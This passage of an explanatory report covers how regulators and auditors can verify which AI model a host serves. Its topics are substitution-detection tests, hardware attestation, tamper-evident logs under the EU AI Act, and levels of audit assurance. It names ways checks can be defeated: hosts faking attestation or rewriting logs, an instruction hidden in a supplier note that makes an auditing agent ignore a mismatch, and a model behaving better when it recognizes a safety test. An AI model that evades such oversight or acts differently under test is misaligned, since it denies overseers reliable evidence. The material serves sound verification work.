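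The tests covered 26 ordinary hosting services for two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and all but three services stayed below 1%. Cheating was simulated by mixing real answers from other models into the advertised model's answers. The table shows how often a test of 200 requests detected a host that replaced Qwen3.8-27B with another model in 10% of its answers.

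| Substitute | Caught with short answers | Caught with long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same model on different platforms, so whether the test detects a substitute can depend on how it is served. With 400 requests, the detection rate for short answers in the first of these rows rises from 33% to 62%, but more requests don't help with long answers from the developer's platform. The test still does much better than equality testing. Mei and colleagues adapted that method to allow for the same honest variation, and it caught none of the substitutions in their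 main comparison.

The test can raise false alarms if its list of legitimate settings is incomplete. When Mei and colleagues left the settings that discourage repetition off that list, the test flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers. Another host documents that it adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. But hosts that stored the weights in a very compact four-bit format nearly always passed with short answers. Whether such a copy counts as the advertised model depends on what the host promised. A contract that named the permitted precision and system prompt would give the auditor a definite standard to test against.

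API-TAIL also requires a copy of the advertised model. An auditor with enough hardware could use it to check a provider hosting Kimi K2.5, but not to check Cursor's Composer 2, because the auditor would not have the weights. A customer could only compare Composer 2's current answers with earlier ones, and since Cursor ships an improved version several times a day, any change could be due to an update.

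An auditor could verify more with some cooperation from the host. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the short summaries of reasoning that some services show beside an answer. Before the service starts, an auditor trains a small add-on for each model, which makes the model's summaries favour a secret set of words. The auditor later counts those words in the published summaries, without access to the host's machines. This can show that a summary fits the advertised model, but a host could write the summary with one model and the answer with another. The researchers point to stronger measures, such as attestation from the host's own hardware, to tie the answer itself to a particular model.

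## What does hardware attestation prove?

Hardware attestation is a processor's signed statement about the software it has loaded. A chip in the host's machine can report the hash of a model's weights, and a customer or regulator in another country can check that report without receiving the weights.

The statement usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields a computation from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts that area's memory with keys that the owner's operating system never holds. Phones use small environments to guard biometric data, and servers have larger ones that can hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attestation as a computationally efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, because the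 chip runs the program normally and only has to sign a short statement about it.

### How a processor signs for its software

The IETF, which sets internet standards, describes the general procedure in *RFC 9334* (2023). When the machine starts, code built permanently into it hashes the next program to load, usually a small loader. The loader then hashes the operating system, and the operating system can hash the application. Each program records the next one's hash before starting it, so a tampered program can't remove its own hash from the record.

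The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, known as a nonce. The processor combines this number with the recorded hashes and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip, or with a second key that the first one certifies. Without the nonce, a host could save a signed result from when its machine ran the right software and replay it later.

The verifier checks the signature and then the certificate, in which the maker states that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. It then compares the hashes with expected values, which have to come from someone who knows what the software should be. If the host publishes its source code and build instructions, a regulator can build the program and check whether the hashes match. Otherwise, a match shows only that the machine is running the same unknown program as before.

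The nonce, a number the verifier sends, proves that the processor signed after the verifier sent it. It doesn't prove when the machine took its measurements, which may be weeks old. The machine's state could also change a moment after it signs.

### From the processor to the AI chip

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA has built these protections into its recent Hopper and Blackwell generations. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each GPU has an identity key fused into it and starts only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. But according to Intel (2026), a GPU on its own "is not a complete TEE" (trusted execution environment). The GPU needs a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, which exchanges keys with the GPU and encrypts the data that passes between them.

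The verifier therefore needs evidence from both chips. In Intel's service, Intel checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, which compares it with its own expected values. One request can cover eight GPUs. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2.5 would fit in the memory of six Blackwell B200 GPUs, so one request could cover a machine that runs it.

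The GPU part of Intel's sample statement lists the chip's identity, the driver and firmware versions, and whether debugging is off. It has no field for the AI model, so a GPU could pass all these checks while running Kimi K2.5, a smaller model or no model at all. To cover the model, a program inside the protected virtual machine has to hash the weights when it loads them and add that hash to the data the processor signs. The verifier then depends on this program to report the weights' hash accurately, which is why the program's own hash matters.

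The protection slows computation much less than it once did. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai ran the same workloads on the same eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its speed, and training lost 10% to 13%. With standard software settings, the loss could be 30% to 40%, mostly for avoidable reasons. The study did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection holds. Its training figure comes from one machine, so it may not apply to a run spread over several regions, like Cursor's.

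### A regulator's check across a border

Suppose a German regulator has a report showing that a weight file passed a safety test. The report gives the file's hash. A company in Singapore says it is running this file for German customers, and the regulator wants to confirm that.

The regulator builds the company's published hosting program and records its hash. It then sends a nonce to the company's machine, which returns statements from the processor and the GPUs. The certificates are valid, the nonce is correct, the program's hash matches the regulator's build, and the weights' hash matches the test report. The table shows what the regulator has learned.

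| Question | What the signed statement shows |
|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Yes, if the maker is honest and only the chip can use its key |
| Which program did the machine load? | The one the regulator built and could inspect |
| Did the program load the tested weights? | Yes, if the program computes the hash correctly |
| Is the statement recent? | The chip signed it after the regulator sent the nonce |
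| Does a hidden system prompt change the answers? | Only if the signed hashes cover the prompt |
| Was the safety test any good? | Nothing |
| Do the host's other machines run the same model? | Nothing |
| Who uses the model, and for what? | Nothing |

Attesting one server doesn't show what a company's other servers are running, and this is the easiest gap for a dishonest host to exploit. A company with 500 servers could keep one for inspectors and run a cheaper model on the other 499. To prevent this, each customer's software can require an attestation statement before every session and encrypt its prompts so that only the attested program can read them. But this protects only the customers whose software makes the check.

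System prompts are easier to cover. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service whose published policy names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. A host that adds its own prompt can look dishonest when its answers are tested, as happened with API-TAIL, and a policy like Microsoft's would let the host prove which prompt it had added. Such services are still uncommon. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of four large vendors offered attested inference through their APIs. It rated attested inference "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or scaling up.

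A mismatch doesn't prove that the host cheated. NVIDIA has warned that some Hopper GPUs can fail attestation after a repair that shuts off faulty memory, because older drivers don't recognize the change as legitimate. Every update to the model also changes the hash, so the regulator would have to decide which updates require a new test.

### Attestable Audits

The German regulator had to take the test report on trust. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, so that the score comes with a signed statement too. The design is for cases where the developer won't hand over its weights and the auditor won't reveal the test, since a developer who knew the questions could train the model on them.

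| Party | What it supplies | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The weights, encrypted | Its own model and the score |
| Auditor | The test program and data, encrypted | The test and the score |
| Regulator | Agreement on the test | The test and the score |
| Amazon, in the prototype | The machine and its signing key | Only encrypted data, if the protection holds |
| User | Prompts, encrypted | The answers, the score and the hashes |

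Before sending anything, the developer and the auditor each check a statement from the protected environment. The statement includes a key, which they use to encrypt their files so that only this environment can decrypt them. The environment then runs the test in an isolated compartment and releases one overall score and a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The score and this second statement go into a public log.

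When the developer later offers the model to users, it loads the weights into another protected environment, which computes their hash and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a statement that links the model, score, prompt and answer. If the model gives a dangerous answer despite a good score, the user can take that statement to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

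An optional first step compresses the model by quantizing it and signs a statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one. This would repair the break in the records caused when the German company in the earlier example converted its model. But Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that a developer could test the compressed version and deploy the full one, treating the first as an approximation of the second. Because the signed statement shows that one file came from the other but not that they behave alike, a regulator would have good reason to insist on testing the version that people will use.

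The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, compressed to four bits per parameter. It used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, and compared the results with those of the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU:

- On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the protected model answered 51.4% correctly and the GPU version 58.9%.
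- On XSum, which tests summaries of news articles, the summaries' average similarity to reference summaries was 0.47 for the protected model and 0.58 for the GPU version.
- On ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke offensive replies, 2.4% of the protected model's answers were toxic, compared with 2.6% for the GPU version. That is a difference of one answer in 500.

The lower scores came from compressing the model and reducing how much text it could consider. The same compressed model scored about as well outside the enclave.

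Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary cores and about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues also report a factor of 21.7, which is the cost of ordinary processors relative to the GPU. The prototype generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, so a 500-token answer would take four and a half minutes instead of two and a half seconds.

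Most of that overhead comes from running without a GPU, and Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest that protected GPUs would remove nearly all of it. The tests are a more lasting limitation. They show that the method can produce a verifiable score, but a score on general knowledge or news summaries is poor evidence of safety. A model that recognized a safety test and behaved better during it would also receive a valid statement.

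### From a signed statement to a legal duty

Even a flawless attestation statement has no settled legal meaning. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the use of trusted execution environments for AI agents and finds that neither the research literature nor regulatory guidance specifies "standard evidence bundles" for linking attestation to legal duties. The paper considers the EU's AI Act and DORA, its law on the digital resilience of financial firms.

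Forough and colleagues suggest that a company may need to show which model, software, tool permissions and hardware processed the regulated data, which parts of the work stayed inside protected environments, and whether any of the evidence was stale. They cite Articles 9 and 17 of the AI Act, which cover risk management and quality management, as a source of such duties, but neither article mentions attestation. The Singaporean company could therefore send the German regulator a valid statement without knowing whether it met any obligation, and a regulator in another country could ask for something different.

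A useful package for this case would probably contain the signed statements and certificates, the source code behind the program's hash, the test report, and a list of the machines that serve German customers. Most of these items exist already, but no rule defines which of them a regulator must accept, or for how long.

Demand for such a rule may be substantial. In a 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, cited by Forough and colleagues, 77% of organizations named DORA as a reason for adopting this kind of protected computing. An industry group that promotes the technology commissioned the survey, so the figure may be inflated.

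Attestation evidence is harder to assemble when a task passes through several machines. An agent might send a request to a second agent in another country, which then uses a tool on a third company's server. Current attestation mostly lets one verifier check one environment. Even if the first agent has checked the second and the second has checked the server, the user has no standard way to decide whether to trust the server. Forough and colleagues list this as an open problem, and it affects any AI product that relies on several hosts.

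### Trusting the chip makers

Attestation replaces trust in the host's claims with trust in the company that made the chip. For large models, that usually means NVIDIA together with Intel or AMD, all of which are American. Georgia Tech quotes the news site Ars Technica as saying that entire industries rely heavily on these three companies' products. Attestable Audits used hardware from Amazon, which is also American. The British company Arm has a competing design, but Forough and colleagues found that researchers had demonstrated many of its uses for agents mainly in prototypes.

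A dishonest chipmaker could certify a key that isn't inside any chip and use it to sign whatever it liked. It could also approve firmware with a hidden weakness, or stop confirming that a foreign customer's certificates are valid. A government with power over the chipmaker might order it to do any of these things. These sources contain no evidence that one has, but a Chinese regulator checking an American host would be relying on companies that answer to the host's government.

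NVIDIA makes the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the expected values and runs the service that compares them with the GPU's measurements. It also collects the IP addresses of the service's users and the identities of the GPUs they check, so it would have a record of a foreign regulator's inspections. Intel offers a way to make the comparison locally, but this method still gets the expected values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

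Outsiders have limited means of checking NVIDIA's work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together "fragmented and incomplete information" from various sources. Only one component of the system was open source, and the paper infers how some parts work because experiments couldn't reach them.

Repeating an audit on hardware from different makers can reduce the dependence on any one maker. Schnabl and colleagues point out that each party could then choose which statement to trust. A regulator could also require all the statements to agree, so that one dishonest maker could not fake a result. But the developer would have to load its secret weights into every machine, and a failure in any one could expose them.

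### When the inspected party owns the machine

The verifier also has to trust whoever physically possesses the hardware. In October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that researchers with physical access to machines had defeated Intel's and AMD's protections, and with them NVIDIA's GPU attestation, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A statement forged this way would pass the German regulator's checks because its signature and certificate would look genuine.

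AMD and Intel both replied that they had not designed their processors to resist such attacks. AMD said it planned no fix, and Intel said the research did not change its earlier position on physical attacks. That position is reasonable for many customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company worries mainly about hackers, other tenants and perhaps a rogue employee, and the cloud company has security guards and a reputation to protect.

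The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees with the makers. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products should address. He says they are attractive because they let one company run the chip while another secures it. If the company that runs the chip can defeat the protection, its customers must again rely on its good behaviour.

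Schneier's objection is strongest for compliance checks, because the party under inspection often owns the machine. The Singaporean company would have a financial reason to cheat and months with its own servers with no inspector nearby. The IETF had already noted in its 2023 document that a verifier might trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns. Schnabl and colleagues, by contrast, said their design would stop physical attackers. They used Amazon's Nitro system, which SecurityWeek's report does not mention, but Amazon both designs that system and owns the machines, so a verifier would have to trust Amazon in both roles.

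Attestation is still useful when the host has little reason to attack its own hardware. It would catch a company that deployed the wrong version by mistake, and it would stop a host from quietly substituting a cheaper model through software alone. Ansari's readiness ratings similarly hold for a cooperative deployer. None of the 20 mechanisms in that study is adequate against a highly capable deployer backed by a state, so proposals for treaty verification call for additional chip features.

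For cases in between, a regulator could require the host to keep its machines in a data centre run by an independent company. Since each chip has its own identity, the regulator could also accept statements only from chips that an inspector had examined and sealed. Either measure would make forgery harder, but the regulator would have to send someone it trusts to the site in Singapore, with permission from the authorities there.

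## When does a log count as evidence?

Hardware attestation can show which model a machine loaded, but an investigator, often working months after the model harmed somebody, also needs to know what it did. A log, a dated record that software writes as it runs, can show this. But the company under investigation usually keeps the log. If the company can edit it without leaving a trace, the investigator cannot tell whether the log is accurate, and it is no better as evidence than the company's own declaration.

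### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice dangerous situations and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

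*Article 19*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, the same minimum that Article 26(6) sets for deployers. Both must keep them longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. These duties take effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

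Both storage duties cover only logs that the company controls. A host is usually neither the provider nor the deployer, so if only the host has a record of which model answered a request, the six-month rule may not apply to that record. These articles also don't require a base model's developer to log anything, unless it provides a high-risk system too.

None of the three articles requires logs to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. A company could store its logs in a text file that any administrator can edit and still satisfy the articles' wording.

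Technical standards may go further. ISO/IEC 24970 is a planned international standard for AI logging, and national standards bodies finished voting on a draft in February 2026. That draft, which the European standards organization CEN lists as *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), includes checks for tampering among the things that logging "can include". It only requires a company to identify what protection its logs need and to protect them with their various users in mind. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage by 5 June 2026. Its European companion, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, was open for comment, and neither was final.

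CEN plans to publish both in mid-2027, about six months before the first high-risk rules apply. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the European standard, companies that follow it would be presumed to comply with Article 12. The draft aims to let an authority determine from the logs whether the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The authority could hardly do this if the company might have rewritten the logs.

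### A chain of three entries

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is to put the hash of each entry into the next one. Suppose a host runs a program that scores job applicants, and its log has three entries: the host loads model version 41, the model gives an applicant a score of 23, and the host loads version 42.

A real log would use SHA-256, but simple arithmetic can illustrate the method. Each entry's hash is the remainder when the entry's number plus three times the previous hash is divided by 97. The first entry is 41 and has no previous hash, so its hash is 41. The second entry is 23, and 23 + 3 × 41 = 146, which leaves a remainder of 49. The third is 42, and 42 + 3 × 49 = 189, which leaves 92.

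The applicant complains, and the host changes the score to 83.

| Entry | Original hash | Correct hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Version 41 loaded | 41 | 41 |
| Applicant scored 23, changed to 83 | 49 | 12 |
| Version 42 loaded | 92 | 78 |

An inspector who recalculates the second hash gets 12, but the log still has 49. If the host replaces the 49 with 12, the third entry no longer fits, because it contains the old value. The host would have to rewrite every later entry as well. (In this toy version it could also pick a score of 120, which happens to leave 49 again, but that trick is impractical with SHA-256.)

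However, a computer can quickly rewrite every later entry, and the new log would pass the inspector's check. The only sign of the change would be that the log now ends in 78 instead of 92. The host must therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator, a customer or a public timestamping service. The outsider learns nothing about the applicants, because it receives only the hash.

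The more often a host lodges a hash of its log, the fewer entries it can alter undetected. If it lodges one every midnight, it can still rewrite the current day's entries, or delete the last few, because a shortened chain is also consistent. A host could also keep two versions of its log and lodge a different hash with each of two regulators. A public register of hashes would expose this, because both regulators could see every hash the host had lodged.

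### Events that nobody recorded

If the host had never recorded the applicant's score, the chain would have had two entries and passed every check. An entry that was false from the start would also pass, because the chain protects an entry only after the host has written it.

A log can be intact but incomplete, which Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, summarize as "Integrity is not coverage". They cite a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have captured only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the recording stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the software's size limit. The hash of such a recording is correct, and an outsider can witness it, but it covers only the part of the page that was recorded.

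Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the recording finished, what larger set it came from, and what the company left out and why. A dishonest company could lie about this too, but it would then have made a false statement rather than just omitting information. Under a similar requirement in the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a company chooses which events to log according to risk and must explain and justify its criteria in its technical documentation. An inspector can then look for events that those criteria should have captured.

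Independent counts also help detect missing log entries. If an employer's records show 1,000 requests to a host and the host's log contains 990, ten are missing from the log. This check fails if the two companies collude. The host could also run the logging program inside a trusted execution environment, which would make it harder to omit or invent events.

### A design for language models

Engineers already log many technical events, but someone may approve a risky release by email. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording technical events and human decisions in the same hash-chained log.

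| Part of the log | Examples of events |
|---|---|
| Training | Fine-tuning starts, a checkpoint is saved, a test produces a score |
| Deployment | A model goes live, its system prompt changes, more users get access |
| Operation | A request arrives, a safety filter triggers, staff open an incident |
| Decisions | A manager approves a release or waives a normal control, or someone vouches for a dataset's licence |

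Each log entry can include identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. If several companies use the same identifiers, an investigator can combine their logs into one timeline. An industry could also add its own rules, such as requiring an approval to be logged before every high-risk deployment. Software could then flag any high-risk deployment without one.

In one scenario, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank could use the log to find which version of the model was running, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who had approved its release to that group of customers. The log shows the order of events but not whether one caused another, so the bank would still have to interview staff and analyse the conversation.

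Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library as a proof of concept. It plugs into a common training tool and a common type of web server, and staff can enter approvals through a command-line program. A verifier recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that does not match. They call the overhead modest but published no measurements of it, and they did not test the library with real auditors or across several companies.

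They also write that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log. As the three-entry example shows, a chain alone can't confirm this. Their design allows for signatures and for storing hashes with an outside service, but the library as they describe it keeps the chain in an ordinary file, without either safeguard.

### Tracing one decision through four companies

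Suppose a Singaporean firm fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 to score job applicants, and an American company hosts the fine-tuned model. In March a German employer uses it and rejects a woman who had taken two years off to care for a child. In September an investigator asks whether the model penalized the career break, and where that behaviour came from.

| Company | What its log should contain | Identifier that leads to the next company |
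|---|---|---|
| German employer (deployer) | The application, the score, the time and the recruiter who reviewed it | The host's request number |
| American host | The request, the model it loaded, the system prompt and settings | The hash of the weights |
| Singaporean firm (modifier) | The fine-tuning run, the dataset, test results and approval | The hash of the starting model |
| Moonshot (base-model provider) | The release of Kimi K2.5, its training data and its tests | None, as the chain ends here |

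The Singaporean firm's part requires careful engineering records. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide to Article 12 for engineers, recommends giving every training run and dataset version a unique number, so that the firm can trace a model back to the data used to develop it.

With the full chain, the investigator can submit the same application many times to Kimi K2.5 and to the fine-tuned model, using the settings in the host's log. If only the fine-tuned model marks the application down for the career break, the Singaporean firm's training is the likely cause. If both do, the behaviour probably came from Moonshot's model. If the effect disappears when the investigator removes the system prompt, whoever wrote the prompt is probably responsible.

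The chain is most likely to break at the first step, between the employer and the host, although nobody appears to have counted how often each step fails. The employer's software may discard the request number. The host may delete its log after a few weeks, or record only a product name, which can refer to different weights from month to month. The employer may also be unable to find its own log. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that most mid-sized companies have policies on how long to keep records, but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

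Without a request number, the investigator could try to match the two logs by time, but a busy host may answer hundreds of requests in the same second. To avoid this problem, a contract could require the host to send the request number and the hash of the weights with every answer. If the employer stored both, it could identify the model even after the host had deleted its log. The employer would still depend on the host to report the right hash, unless the host's hardware attested to it.

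The later steps have other weaknesses. Converting the weights to another file format changes their hash. Moonshot has no contract with the employer and may not answer its questions. The model may also have worked as designed while the recruiter approved its scores without reading them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss such failures of delegation and oversight, and therefore don't meet Article 12's requirements. This reading goes beyond the article's explicit wording but fits its aim of identifying risks. It would also mean logging more about what employees do.

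### Personal data and how long to keep it

Logs that are more useful to an investigator also tend to reveal more about people. The hiring log contains job applications, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs can become a way to surveil workers and users. They suggest recording hashes and redacted summaries in the shared log and keeping the full text in a separate store with stricter access.

A plain hash does not hide short pieces of information. A century has about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and keeping that number secret.

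The same arrangement helps when someone has a right to have their data erased. Deleting an entry would break the chain, but if the entry holds only a hash, the company can delete the application and its random number and leave the entry in place. Lawyers may still argue over whether the leftover hash is personal data. Once the application is deleted, the investigator can no longer resubmit it to the models.

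Six months may be too short as well. The applicant in the example complained just in time, but a pattern of discrimination might take years to notice. For irreversible harm, CEN's draft of the European standard would require companies to keep logs until the harm can be identified and traced to its cause. But data-protection law limits how long companies can keep personal data. A sensible compromise is to delete applications early and keep entries about versions, settings and approvals for years, since those contain little about the applicants. Companies along the supply chain would also have to agree on the same retention periods, because an investigator can't trace a decision past the first company that has deleted its log.

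### Cost

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledges that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. Storage is usually the smaller problem. A host that handles 10 million requests a day and writes a kilobyte for each would accumulate about 1.8 terabytes in six months, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping the full text of long documents, at 100 kilobytes per request, would take about 180 terabytes.

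Using millions of entries is harder. Ojewale and colleagues say companies will need software to summarize them and pick out anomalies. A small employer could reasonably expect its supplier to provide this software.

### Trade secrets and data that can't leave the country

A host's log can also contain its customers' secrets. Programmers who use Composer 2 send it their employers' source code, and those employers would not want a foreign regulator to copy it. In addition, EU law restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval.

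Selective disclosure lets a company reveal some log entries while keeping the others secret. One method uses a Merkle tree, in which the company hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The company gives this final hash to an outsider. To prove later that an entry belongs to a log of a million, it reveals the entry and 20 hashes, from which the outsider can recalculate the final hash.

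Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement between companies. Moonshot could publish a signed pointer to a log entry about a safety test, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and the file's hash. The Singaporean firm could copy the pointer into its own log. In a later dispute, an inspector with permission to see Moonshot's records could find the full entry and compare it with what Moonshot had published.

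A company that chooses which log entries to reveal will naturally pick flattering ones, so the inspector should choose them instead, either at random or by request number, after the company has submitted the log's final hash. The log can stay in China while a hash goes abroad, which also avoids some restrictions on moving data. But someone still has to read the entries, and Chinese law might require a Chinese auditor to do it, whom the foreign regulator would have to trust.

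### Logs held by a third party

Ojewale and colleagues describe another option, a ledger run by a neutral organization that collects entries from every company in the supply chain. The investigator in the hiring case could then search one log instead of asking four companies in four countries. The entries would also survive if the host went bankrupt or deleted its own copy.

Companies are likely to resist sending full log entries to such a body, which would be an attractive target for hackers. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft international standard gives third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and later deletion. Companies would more readily accept a ledger that held only hashes, but it could not replace a lost log. If the American host deleted its records, the hashes would prove that the records had existed but would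 not show which model had scored the applicant.

A court in the country where the neutral organization is based could also order it to hand over the entries or stop it from sending them abroad. Copies in several countries would protect against one government blocking access, but each copy would give another government a chance to demand the contents. Full entries could therefore stay with the companies or with a trusted body in each country, while the hashes, which reveal little, could be copied everywhere.

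## What can an outside auditor establish?

Few customers can interpret a host's logs or a processor's signed statement, and companies have good reasons not to publish their weights and security plans. An outside auditor can examine this material in confidence and publish only its conclusion. The value of that conclusion depends on what the auditor could see, who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the audited model is still the one in use.

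### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. At level 1 the auditor relies heavily on the company's word, and at level 4 assumes that the company may be trying to deceive. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor must assume | Cost |
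|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | That the company's statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Also the model's raw output scores, samples of logs, computing records, safety documents and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
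| 3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, and any system, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs from all infrastructure, and physical sites at short notice | That the hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools are sound | Several million dollars a year |

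A level 1 auditor could report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. A level 3 auditor could rule out a large secret training run if the records of computing power are complete. Level 4, which is meant for cases such as a treaty between rival governments, adds hardware attestation and unannounced inspections.

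The level of the audit could have determined whether an auditor learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. A level 1 auditor could have tested whether the model helps people write malware, but would have taken Cursor's account of the training mostly on trust. A level 2 auditor would probably have found the base model through computing records, internal documents and interviews with engineers.

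Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1. They cite as an early example a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They recommend level 1 for every developer within about a year of the state of the art, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought heavy investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. No experiment has yet compared how many problems auditors find at each level. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, which would gain from more demand for audits.

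### Grading the auditor's independence

An auditor who has no ties to a company can still share its blind spots. In September 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander published a protocol that grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- **Control of the auditor.** A system or team that reviews itself gets 0, a second team in the same company 1, an outside firm that the company pays 2, and an auditor whom a regulator or other third party appoints and pays 3.
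- **Shared technology.** The grade is 0 if the auditor's AI tools run on the same model as the audited system, 1 if they use another version but share other components, 2 if the model and tools come from another vendor, and 3 if the two sides share no trained component.
- **Strength of the evidence.** The system's own account gets 0, ordinary logs from its provider 1, signed logs whose hashes an outsider holds 2, and records from attested hardware 3.

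The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because a company could get an undeserved good report by exploiting a single weak point. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the protocol to an AI agent that compares suppliers' invoices with purchase orders and delivery receipts and flags mismatches.

| Who audits the agent | Control | Technology | Evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
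| An internal team, using a second agent from the same model family | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An outside firm, using another vendor's model and fixed matching rules | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in a note, and it makes the agent ignore a mismatch. The internal team's agent comes from the same model family, so the instruction will probably fool it too. The outside firm would have a better chance of finding it. An employee could also edit the log afterwards without the internal team noticing, but the outside firm would detect the edit from the hashes held elsewhere.

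Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate this with a simple model. They assume that when the first agent misses a fault, a second agent from the same family misses it for the same reason 90% of the time. The second agent catches nearly all the rest, or 9.9% of the faults the first agent missed. If the internal team reports 60% of what its agent catches, it discloses only 5.9% of the missed faults. An outside firm using the same model family would disclose slightly more, at 8.9%. An internal team with different technology and attested records would disclose at least 51.6%.

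These percentages come from assumed values, not from real audits. With other plausible values for the first two assumptions, the 5.9% could be between 2% and 16%. Some measurements do support the concern about shared technology. In earlier research that the paper cites, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent ones, although those judges were scoring text, not conducting audits.

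The overall grade also leaves out useful detail. The internal team with different technology scores 1 overall, but in the model it catches more of the hardest faults than an audit that scores 2 on every scale, which catches 45.8%. A buyer should therefore ask for all three grades.

An auditor has to know which models both sides use to grade shared technology, so the protocol caps the grade at 1 if a company won't disclose which models its own was derived from. When Composer 2 launched, an auditor could have checked it with a tool built on Kimi K2.5 and wrongly believed the two models were unrelated.

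### From a legal requirement to a test

An auditor also needs specific requirements to check, and laws are often too general to provide them. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review of research on regulatory compliance in which 96 of the 255 studies that reported a challenge named the abstractness of regulations.

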